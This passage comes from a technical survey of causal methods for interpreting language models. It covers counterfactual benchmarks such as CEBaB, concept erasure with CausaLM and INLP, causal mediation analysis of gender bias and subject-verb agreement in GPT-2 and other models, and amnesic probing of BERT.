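| | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
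| | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

The raw comparison is the difference between average predictions on texts with and without the concept. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) erases a concept from the vectors without retraining the encoder, and it has no control task. Feder and colleagues suggest this is why it overestimated the effects so much.

CausaLM's estimates were never more than 0.039 from the effect measured with the counterfactual texts. This error is small when the effect is 0.6, but for race in the balanced data, the estimate was more than three times the true effect. Part of the excess may be unrelated to race, since two separately trained classifiers will differ a little, and absolute differences can't cancel out when averaged.

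The raw comparison did worse partly because it averages the predictions before taking absolute differences, whereas the other columns take an absolute difference for each text. If adjectives make some reviews look more positive and others more negative, these effects cancel in the raw comparison. Its figure of 0.010 for adjectives is therefore not only a result of confounding.

Without counterfactual texts, researchers can still check what information the encoder has lost. After the extra training, a new classifier could recover gender or adjectives from the vectors only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by just 2 to 10 percentage points. Feder and colleagues caution that the extra training may have damaged other concepts they did not test.

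They relied on a similar plausibility check for topics, because removing a topic from a review would mean rewriting the whole text. Retraining the encoder to discard information about the topic most typical of films changed predictions most for film reviews (0.207 in the balanced data) and least for electronics (0.140). Removing a concept from the encoder in this way can also make a classifier more robust. Classifiers trained on the aggressive gender data scored 92.4% on balanced test data with the original BERT and 97.1% with the retrained copy.

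Feder and colleagues acknowledge that the gender and race tests do not quite measure what CausaLM estimates. CausaLM removes the concept, but the counterfactual sentences replace one gender or race with another. Only the adjectives test also removes the concept from the sentences, but deleting adjectives can leave a sentence ungrammatical.

### CEBaB: a test with edited reviews

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB to compare explanation methods on more natural text. They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited them to change the opinion on one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unknown. "Unknown" means the review no longer expresses an opinion on that aspect. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The dataset has 15,089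 texts in all. Five workers labeled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars.

In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the edit's goal. Changing the description of the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average. The same change raised them by 0.98 stars for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. The effects on a BERT classifier trained on the original task followed the same order, with increases of 1.90, 1.42, 1.27 and 0.75 stars, but service and ambiance affected the classifier more than they affected people.

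To score an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues compare its estimate for each review with the actual change in the classifier's output:

ICaCE-Error = average of Dist(actual change, estimated change)

Both changes are vectors with one number per star rating. Dist can compare their directions (cosine distance), their lengths, or both at once (L2 distance). A lower Dist is better in every case. CEBaB considers it most useful to explain why a model gave a particular output for a real input, so it measures effects on individual reviews.

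The simplest baseline uses another original review whose aspects match those of the edited one. To estimate the effect of bad food on a review with good food and a rude waiter, it samples a different review with bad food and a rude waiter and takes the difference between the two predictions. The baseline doesn't use the human edits, and a separate classifier supplies the aspect labels.

| Method (BERT, five-star task) | Direction | Length | Both |
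|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Raw comparison | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

S-Learner fits a simple regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels. TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to moving the text's vector in a concept's direction. ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts. The matching-review baseline gave the best estimates of length and nearly the best of direction, and only S-Learner clearly beat it on the combined measure. When the classifier only had to distinguish positive from negative reviews, the baseline's combined error was 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the next-best methods.

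CausaLM did poorly here despite its earlier success, but the tests were different. An average can be accurate even when the errors for individual texts are large, because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. CausaLM also can't account for whether an edit makes the food better or worse, since it can only remove the concept. The matching baseline and S-Learner were both given this information. Abraham and colleagues suggest that CausaLM may also have done poorly because it trains a new model, while INLP and the matching baseline use the original one.

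The human edits also contain errors. In one pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" is labeled negative for ambiance and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" is labeled unknown. The rating rises from one star to five, and CEBaB attributes the whole increase to ambiance, although changing "hated" to "loved" reverses the opinion of the entire visit.

Consistency was also a problem in 176 cases where the same review and the same goal produced two different edits. In most of these pairs, the majority ratings differed by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues regard this as minor, but for ambiance and noise, one star is more than the average effect of changing the aspect from negative to positive. Some of the error in the table may therefore come from the edits rather than the explanation methods.

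### Counterfactuals written by language models

Toker and colleagues object that CEBaB's reviews are short, that it has only four concepts, and that its human edits only approximate the true counterfactuals. Their own datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence, and use texts that a language model writes from a specified causal model. To make the texts more varied, they give the language model a writer's persona and a template based on a real text. They keep both the same for a text and its counterfactual.

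The quality guarantee comes from this procedure, but Toker and colleagues call the counterfactuals "silver" rather than gold because the process and the texts are synthetic. A counterfactual can be exact under the causal model and still be poorly written, or express a concept less clearly than a person would.

They also introduced order-faithfulness, a measure that checks whether an explanation method ranks two concept changes in the same order as their actual effects, so it can score methods that rate importance on an arbitrary scale. Methods that look for matching texts again did best overall, this time using vectors from a model fine-tuned on the dataset, but they still had much room for improvement. Changing demographic concepts such as race had very little effect on some language models, including GPT-4o. Toker and colleagues think that training after pretraining may have reduced the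 models' sensitivity to these concepts.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) checks each edited text. A language model first proposes concepts that distinguish the predicted classes and labels every text with them. It then rewrites a text to change one concept and labels the new version from scratch. The rewrite passes only if the target concept has the intended value and the other concepts have not changed. In one example, the model writes "Today I ate a bright orange, firm papaya", and must then label the fruit as tasty to meet the first condition.

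These tests can catch a rewrite that misses its target or changes another concept on the list, but not one that changes something off the list, for example by correcting typos. The same language model does the rewriting and the checking, so if it wrongly treats "firm" as meaning "tasty", it may make that mistake in both. Human labels, like those in CEBaB, would provide a more independent test.

Counterfactual inputs can also show whether a language model's explanation of its own answer is accurate. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates how much each concept affects the answers by comparing responses to original and counterfactual questions. It then compares these effects with those that the model's explanations imply. The estimates assume that similar concepts have effects of similar size within a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction.

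### Editing real sentences by rule

Grammatical properties are easier to edit than opinions because rules determine which words must change. Amini and colleagues used such rules to edit real Spanish sentences from two collections annotated with grammatical structure. For example, making "programador" feminine in "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") also requires changing its article and adjective, which gives "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The second "el" stays the same because it belongs to "código".

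Their algorithm finds these words in the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. For each suitable noun, it copies the sentence, changes the noun's gender or number, and adjusts the words that have to agree with it, which can include the verb when the number changes. It changes gender only for nouns that refer to people and animals, because a noun like "puente" ("bridge") is always masculine and a feminine version would violate positivity.

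The algorithm changes grammatical gender without otherwise adjusting the sentence's meaning, so it turns "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies") into the same sentence about a man. Amini and colleagues accept such odd results because these sentences separate grammatical gender from the topics that usually accompany it. A native speaker checked 100 edited sentences and judged 73 of them accurate.

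For a noun with dictionary form *ℓ* in context *z*, the effect of gender on its representation **r** is:

Δ(*ℓ*, *z*) = **r**(masculine, *ℓ*, *z*) − **r**(feminine, *ℓ*, *z*)

Δ is a vector, and its average over all sentences is the ATE. Amini and colleagues compared this paired estimate with a naive one, the average over the original masculine sentences minus the average over the original feminine ones. The naive estimate also includes any differences in what the two groups of sentences are about. For a multilingual BERT, the paired estimates from the two collections pointed in nearly the same direction, while the naive estimates agreed less with the paired ones. Estimates from translated templates differed considerably from those for both collections, which supports the concern that template results may not hold for ordinary text.

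The average effect also helped to predict the effect of edits to individual sentences. Amini and colleagues masked a noun, added or subtracted the average effect, and compared the resulting word predictions with those for the edited sentence. For gender, shifting by the paired estimate reduced the mean divergence between the two sets of predictions from 3.75 to 1.53. The naive estimate, which is harder to interpret causally, did almost as well for gender (1.74) and slightly better than the paired one for number (2.25 against 2.41).

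The difference was clearest with ordinary probes, which they trained to predict the noun's gender from a vector meant to summarise the whole sentence. Accuracy was above 90% on the original sentences but fell to around 60% on a test set that also contained the edited sentences, where chance is about 50%. If that set had equal numbers of original and edited sentences, the probes would have been right on only about 30% of the edited ones, usually predicting the original gender instead.

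Amini and colleagues conclude that such probes overestimate how well the representations encode gender, because the probes also learn from the context. A probe that has learned to associate giving birth with feminine nouns will get the original sentence about the six babies right and the edited one wrong. The algorithm's mistakes could explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it, since the native speaker approved 76% of the gender edits. Adding edited sentences to the training data improved accuracy considerably, but it stayed well below the original figure. Probes on the noun's own vector lost less accuracy, so the overestimate occurs mainly in probes on the sentence summary.

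## Which units carry subject-verb agreement

To find out which parts of a network carry the subject's number to the verb, researchers change individual neurons or attention heads and measure the effect on the verb prediction. In an early experiment on a recurrent network, two neurons had a far larger effect than any others.

### Number units in a recurrent network

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studies an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. Lakretz and colleagues disabled one unit at a time by fixing its activation at zero (ablation) and tested the network on agreement each time. If the network stored grammatical number in only a few units, disabling one of them should cause a sharp drop in accuracy.

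The test sentences were generated from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. In the simplest, the verb came right after the subject ("the boy greets the guy"). Others had adverbs or a prepositional phrase in between ("the boy near the car greets the guy"). Disabling unit 988 seriously hurt performance only when the subject was singular, and disabling unit 776 only when it was plural. A dash in the table marks a drop of less than 10 points.

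| Sentence begins | All units active | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

No other unit, when disabled, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the sentences with an attractor. The controlled sentences made this pattern easier to see. On the natural sentences of Linzen and colleagues, disabling unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but disabling unit 988 reduced it by less than 10 percentage points.

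Each unit in an LSTM has a memory cell, and its value changes with every word:

*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ *C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ *C̃*ₜ

*C*ₜ is the stored value after word *t*, and *C̃*ₜ is a candidate value that the network computes from the current input. The forget gate *f*ₜ and the input gate *i*ₜ, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the old value stays and how much of the candidate enters. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", unit 988 clears its memory at "boy" and stores a new value. At "cars", its forget gate is close to 1 and its input gate is close to 0, so the plural noun hardly changes the stored value. Just before the verb, the unit's output raises the probability of singular verb forms. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

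To find what opens and closes these gates at the right words, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure from the activity of all units. Unit 1150 had one of the highest weights. Its activity rises between the subject and its verb and drops right after the verb, even if another noun and verb come in between. It also has unusually strong connections to both number units. These connections push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), also describes unit 1150 as a signal for when to store and release number.

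The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than for the number units. Disabling it alone did not bring accuracy down to chance, but disabling it together with the other units that tracked sentence structure reduced accuracy on most sentences with an attractor. Its specific role is inferred from its activity and connections.

Disabling either number unit made little difference when the verb followed the subject directly or after one or two simple adverbs, so the network had another source of information about number. A linear classifier could read the subject's number from the remaining units, but after an attractor such as "cars" it predicted the number of that noun instead. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten units that behaved like this. Disabling all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than disabling random sets of ten did. Disabling units one at a time had not revealed them,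 presumably because the others could compensate for any one.

Ablation sets a unit to zero, a value it may never take at that point in an ordinary sentence, so the drop in accuracy could partly reflect the unusual value itself. The drop also does not show what information the unit carries, since ablating a unit that helps with every kind of prediction would lower accuracy on agreement too.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

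*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) avoided both problems by replacing a neuron's activation with the value it has on an edited sentence. The paper took its definitions from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause affects an outcome. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may affect the disease too. The aspirin is then a mediator. In a language model, the edit to the sentence corresponds to the drug and a neuron to the aspirin.

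They used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The odds of "he" over "she", written *y*, are therefore about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and *y* is about 13.1. The total effect (TE) is the relative change in these odds:

TE = *y*(man) / *y*(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

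To measure the role of a neuron *z*, the researcher needs two more runs. In one, the sentence still contains "nurse", but *z* takes the value it has when the sentence contains "man". This gives the natural indirect effect (NIE), the part of the effect that passes through *z*:

NIE = *y*(nurse, *z* from "man") / *y*(nurse) − 1

In the other run, the sentence contains "man", but *z* keeps its value from "nurse". This gives the natural direct effect (NDE), the part that bypasses *z*:

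NDE = *y*(man, *z* from "nurse") / *y*(nurse) − 1

For instance, if changing one neuron raised the odds from 0.14 to 0.21, that neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5. "Natural" means that *z* takes a value from a real sentence rather than a constant such as zero. All three effects are averages over many prompts.

Vig and colleagues studied neurons using 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions, and changed the neurons at the position of the profession word. They studied attention heads using sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, and changed the head's attention weights.

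They report three findings about gender bias:

- It is sparse. In GPT-2 Small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and about 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of all neurons.
- It is synergistic, meaning that some components have a larger effect together than separately. The individual effects of all neurons in GPT-2 Small add up to 4.0, but changing every neuron at once has an effect of 112.3. The heads acted mostly independently. Their separate effects added up to within 12% of their joint effect.
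- It is decomposable. For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects add up to approximately the total effect, which nothing guarantees in a nonlinear network. For all neurons together this is true by definition, because changing every neuron reproduces the edited sentence and leaves no direct effect.

The evidence for synergy among neurons is weaker than the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 suggests, because these effects are relative changes in odds. If two neurons each double the odds, their individual effects are 1 and sum to 2. Changing both would quadruple the odds, an effect of 3, even if neither neuron influenced the other. On a single prompt, many tiny effects that sum to 4.0 could compound to about 54. Much of the gap could therefore come from adding effects that combine by multiplication, and interaction between neurons may explain the rest.

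### Agreement in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet

Finlayson and colleagues applied the same method to agreement, using six sentence structures with 300 prompts each:

| Structure | Example, with the correct verb |
|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete *confuses* |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers *like* |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently *admire* |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately *avoids* |
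| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars *approves* |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love *confuses* |

They tested five sizes of GPT-2, from DistilGPT-2 with 6 layers to GPT-2 XL with 48. They also tested Transformer-XL, a left-to-right model that can use a longer context, and XLNet, which learns to predict the words of a sentence in many orders.

Their edit, called swap-number, replaces the subject with its other form, such as "athletes" for "athlete". Here *y* is the odds of the wrong verb form over the right one, so a model that gets agreement right has a *y* below 1. After the swap, the form that was wrong becomes right, and its odds become 1 / *y*(plural). The total effect is therefore:

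TE = 1 / (*y*(singular) × *y*(plural)) − 1

When the subject and verb were adjacent, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size. They were higher when adverbs separated the subject and verb, and lower when a prepositional phrase or a relative clause did. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects. Models with random weights had total effects near zero, so the effect comes from training. Ravfogel and colleagues later studied relative clauses by changing how BERT encodes them.

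Adverbs produced this increase even though they put the verb further from its subject. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an adverb signals that a verb is coming. They found that adverbs made both verb forms more probable, but raised the probability of the correct one more. The type of material between subject and verb thus matters more than its length. Two adverbs joined by "and" are as long as a short prepositional phrase, but only the phrase weakened agreement.

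### What a large total effect means

Moderate odds can produce a total effect in the thousands, so an effect of that size does not imply near-perfect agreement. If *y* is 0.02 for both singular and plural subjects, the total effect is 1 / 0.0004 − 1 = 2,499, and the correct form has about 98% of the probability that the two forms share. If *y* falls to 0.01 for both, the correct form's share rises by only about one percentage point, to 99%, but the total effect roughly quadruples, to 9,999.

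A model can have a large total effect and still choose the wrong verb. If *y* is 2 for singular subjects and 0.0002 for plural ones, the total effect is again 2,499, but the model makes the wrong verb twice as probable as the right one whenever the subject is singular. The total effect measures how strongly the subject's number shifts the odds, not how often the model is right. It is also an average of ratios, so a few prompts with extreme odds can dominate it.

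Finlayson and colleagues describe their measure as a margin rather than an accuracy, and they report the odds of the correct form separately for singular and plural subjects. In GPT-2 Medium, those odds were higher for plural subjects in every structure. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the model treats the plural verb as a default, which is plausible because English marks only the third person singular in the present tense.

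### Whether two layer profiles mean two mechanisms

Finlayson and colleagues looked for where agreement depends on individual neurons by comparing the 5% of neurons with the highest indirect effects in each layer. In GPT-2, when the verb came right after the subject, including inside a relative clause, these neurons' indirect effects kept rising towards the top layers. When anything separated the subject and verb, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the bottom layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top.

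All sizes of GPT-2 and Transformer-XL had these profiles, though in larger GPT-2 models the peaks were lower and covered more layers. XLNet had only one profile, which resembled the one for separated subjects and verbs. With random weights, GPT-2's effects were tiny and stayed close to zero above the bottom layer, so the profiles come from training rather than the architecture alone.

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL use one mechanism when the subject and verb are adjacent and another when they are separated, much like the LSTM. They suspect that XLNet learns only one mechanism because it is trained on words in many different orders.

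However, the two profiles could come from the position of the changed neurons rather than from two separate mechanisms. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the top-layer vector of the last word it has read. After "The athlete", the last word is the subject, so changing its top-layer neurons can change the prediction directly. After "The kids gently", the last word is "gently". Changing the top-layer neurons of "kids" then has no effect, because no layer remains in which attention could move the information to "gently".

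Vig and colleagues changed neurons at the position of the edited word. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, the effect would have to fall to zero in the top layer whenever other words separated the subject from the verb. This would explain why adding one adverb changes how the effect varies across layers. It would also fit the results for XLNet, which makes each prediction at the position of the missing word and so never at the subject.

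Position can't be the whole explanation, though. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, also found two profiles in BERT models, which predict the verb at its own masked position in every structure. They too think the profiles leave open whether a model has two separate mechanisms or computes agreement in one way and then uses the result differently depending on the sentence.

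The evidence for two mechanisms is stronger in the LSTM, where disabling different units impaired agreement in different sentences. A similar test in GPT-2 would be to disable the neurons that matter most for agreement between adjacent words and check whether the model still gets agreement right across an intervening phrase.

Finlayson and colleagues compared which neurons were important in each structure. They scored how similar the structures are grammatically, for instance by whether they contain a relative clause, and compared these scores with the overlap between the sets of neurons. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, similar structures tended to share more neurons. Some of this match reflects the researchers' choices, since layer 21 had the best match and they had increased the weight of distance in the scores to bring them closer to human intuition. XLNet's structures shared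 fewer neurons despite their common profile, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism.

### Attention heads and position

The results for attention heads were much harder to interpret. Finlayson and colleagues applied the swap-number edit to the heads of GPT-2 Small and found no consistent pattern. Some heads had positive effects and others negative, and for most structures the effects summed to nearly zero. They think these effects may be noise.

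The method may have been unsuited to the question. If they changed attention weights, as Vig and colleagues did, they would have missed any head that attends equally to "athlete" and "athletes". Replacing one word with the other changes the information in the subject's vector, and such a head could pass that information to the verb without any change in its attention weights.

Setting each head to zero gave more consistent results. One head in the bottom layer mattered in every structure, but it always attended to the second word of the prompt, which is the subject in five of the six structures. The head could therefore help with agreement on these prompts just by attending to a fixed position, and it might not help in sentences with a different word order.

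### Groups of neurons

Single-neuron tests can miss neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons carry the subject's number and either is enough to produce the correct verb. Changing either one alone has no effect, so both appear irrelevant. Changing several neurons at once can reveal such pairs. Finlayson and colleagues suggested intervening on groups of components to see how they work together, and Mueller and colleagues did so with neurons.

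They ranked the neurons by their individual effects and changed the top 0.5% or 1% together, then added the next group until they had changed all the neurons. In XGLM, a multilingual left-to-right model with 25,600 neurons, changing 4.5% of them was enough to match the total effect for simple agreement in English. The effect peaked at 16.5% and then declined. When a relative clause separated the subject and verb, nearly every added group increased the effect, which suggests that most of the network contributes to agreement in such sentences.

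For simple agreement, the total effect in multilingual BERT was close to zero, but changing only the best neurons produced an effect of about 340. Mueller and colleagues conclude that many neurons in the model are sensitive to agreement, but that even more push weakly in the opposite direction. If so, tests of the model's output would underestimate its sensitivity to grammar.

The effect of 340 is evidence of what the selected neurons can do during the procedure, which may differ from what they do when the model reads ordinary text. Partway through, some neurons have values from a sentence about one doctor and others from a sentence about several. Each value comes from a real sentence, but no real sentence need produce the combination. The procedure also doesn't fully solve the problem of duplicates, since neurons with little effect on their own enter the group late.

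### The same test in other languages

Mueller and colleagues translated the English sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They tested XGLM, multilingual BERT and a separate BERT-type model for each language. The method compares single tokens, so they could use only subjects and verbs that the model does not split into several tokens. This limited them to common words and well-represented languages.

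Both layer profiles appeared in every language. Within English, many of the 30 neurons with the highest effects were the same across different agreement structures. Two random sets of 30 from BERT's 9,984 neurons would have only an 8.6% chance of sharing any.

They also checked whether the neurons were simply responding to familiar word pairs. The neurons with the highest effects on pairs such as "coaxial cable" and on plausible descriptions such as "red apple" had almost no overlap with the agreement neurons.

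The overlap across languages was much smaller. In XGLM it was still above chance for every structure, but in multilingual BERT it was above chance only for some comparisons involving prepositional phrases. Most agreement neurons were specific to one language, even in XGLM.

### Different kinds of agreement in newer models

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) studied this question in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Mistral. It used BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical with ungrammatical English sentences, with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, the study compared how strongly each unit activated at the end of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and selected the 1% of units with the largest difference.

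The selection was stable. Sets selected from two separate halves of the data shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. When grammatical sentences were instead split into two arbitrary groups, the overlap was about 1%, as expected by chance.

They then disabled the units chosen from one half of the pairs and tested the model on the other half. A model is correct on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, over all phenomena and models:

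| Intervention | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Set 0.5% of units to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| Set 1% of units to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Set 5% of units to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| Set 1% of units to the mean activation | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Disabling a small group of selected units clearly does more damage than disabling random ones, but at 5% of units, random ones do almost as much damage. The gap also narrows when the units are set to a single model-wide mean activation instead of zero. That mean is almost zero in five of the seven models, so the extra damage from random units probably comes from the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma. Disabling the selected 1% reduced accuracy by 20.91 points in Gemma but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek.

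The main result is that the units selected for one kind of agreement overlap more with those for other kinds of agreement (15% to 23% on average, depending on the kind) than with those for other phenomena (6% to 8%). Besides subject-verb agreement, BLiMP tests agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") and between pronouns such as "herself" and the words they refer to. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category within these models.

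Another of their controls makes the conclusion less secure. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with an unrelated word, making the sentences odd but still grammatical. The units that responded to this change had a 13.33% overlap with the agreement units, slightly below the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement, 15%. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

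The method also measures something slightly different from the earlier ones, because it selects units by their activity at the end of a sentence, after the model has read the wrong verb. These units may respond to the agreement error without having carried the subject's number to the verb.

Languages again shared some units but not most. In Gemma, the agreement units for English and Russian overlapped by about 10% on average, compared with 2% for English and Chinese. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared subject-verb agreement across 57 languages and found more overlap between languages with more similar grammar. This fits Mueller and colleagues' findings for XGLM and covers many more languages.

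### Shared attention heads

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, object that analyses based on probing, such as the study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, do not test whether the components they identify directly affect a model's behaviour. This is unfair for the individual phenomena, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not train a probe, and they disabled the units they found and measured the change in accuracy on new sentences.

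The objection is reasonable for the claim about shared units. They found the overlap between kinds of agreement by comparing lists of units, and did not disable the shared units to see whether accuracy fell on several kinds of agreement at once. They acknowledge that their analyses are "primarily correlational" and that the importance of the shared units needs further causal tests. A direct test would select units using determiner-noun pairs, disable those units, and measure accuracy on subject-verb agreement.

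Kumon and Yanaka looked for shared mechanisms by replacing the outputs of attention heads and other components in Pythia and Gemma 3 models. They measured the effects with a version of the log-odds score from CausalGym, a benchmark for causal methods. Independent changes to the odds add up on a logarithmic scale, which avoids the problem with summing relative changes.

They applied this method to two other phenomena, not to agreement. The first is the link between a word such as "who" and the gap it fills, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked". If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs an object such as "her" after "liked". The second is the use of "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question.

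In Pythia 1B, the same three heads in the middle layers carried information about "who" and similar words to the verb in all seven constructions tested. No such common mechanism was found for "any" and "ever".

In a further experiment, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the activations of these three heads by factors of up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy improved on sentences with gaps, as expected, but also on subject-verb agreement. All of the improvement in agreement came from sentences with a prepositional phrase or relative clause between the subject and verb. They suggest that the heads may more generally capture relations between words that depend on the structure of the sentence.

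This is causal evidence that the heads can affect long-distance agreement, at least in Pythia 1B, but it doesn't show that they carry the subject's number. Amplifying them might instead help the model identify which noun is the subject, while other components carry that noun's number. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could replace the heads' outputs on "The mother behind the cars" with their outputs on "The mothers behind the cars" and check whether the predicted verb becomes plural.

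## Removing a linguistic property from a representation

Researchers can remove a property from the whole representation, rather than change individual neurons, and check whether the model's predictions get worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) does this with BERT. If predictions get worse, the model was using the property. If they stay the same, the model was not relying on the property at that point in the network, even if a probe can predict it accurately. The model may still have used the property in an earlier layer.

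In the main experiments, Elazar and colleagues erased a property from the vector that BERT's top layer computes for each word. They then passed the altered vector to the output layer, which predicts the word. Unlike CausaLM, amnesic probing leaves BERT's parameters unchanged.

### Iterative nullspace projection

To erase a property, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), one of the baselines in the tests of CausaLM and CEBaB. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed it to remove information about gender from word vectors. The algorithm has three steps:

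1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the classifier's null space, which contains every vector that the classifier's weights multiply to zero. The classifier can then no longer tell the classes apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and return to step 2. Stop when no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

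For a classifier with a single direction **θ**, the projection of a representation **h** is:

**h**′ = **h** − ((**θ** · **h**) / (**θ** · **θ**)) **θ**

If **h** = (3, 1) and **θ** = (1, 0), then **θ** · **h** is 3 and **θ** · **θ** is 1, so the projection subtracts (3, 0) from **h** and leaves (0, 1). A vector (−2, 1) from the other class would also become (0, 1), so the classifier could no longer separate the two.

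One round is often not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. If the two classes also tended to differ in their second number, a new classifier could use the direction (0, 1). Removing that direction too would leave only (0, 0), which would also erase anything else that the second number encoded.

A classifier for 41 classes has up to 41 directions, and each round removes all of them. Eighteen rounds can therefore remove up to 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors.

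INLP also removes only what a linear classifier can find. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. This limitation matters less in the top layer of BERT, where only a linear output layer follows the erasure. If the property is erased in an earlier layer, the nonlinear layers that follow may recover it.

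### Two controls

Removing any information from a vector can make word prediction worse. Elazar and colleagues therefore used a control that removes the same number of directions as INLP, chosen at random. If the control worsens prediction as much as INLP does, INLP's effect is not evidence that the model uses the property.

INLP may also remove features that merely correlate with the property, as a word's position in the sentence does with its grammatical role. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues used a restoration control, in which they appended 32 numbers encoding the correct label, such as "noun", to each erased vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to account for the damage; otherwise, INLP also removed other useful information.

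The recovered accuracy should be compared with a score higher than BERT's normal accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues added the labels and retrained without erasing anything, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above normal. In the main experiment, where BERT's normal accuracy is about 94%, a full recovery should therefore reach 97% or 98%.

### What BERT needed to predict words

They tested six properties. Coarse part of speech has 12 classes, such as noun and verb, and fine part of speech has 45. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. Named-entity labels mark names, such as those of people and places. The last two are whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one. Except in the second column, the numbers in the table are word-prediction accuracies in percent.

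| Property | Directions removed | After INLP | Random control | Restoration control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

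Accuracy before erasure is so high because the input included the word BERT had to predict. The experiment therefore tests what information BERT needs to identify a word from that word's own vector, which is easier than predicting it from context.

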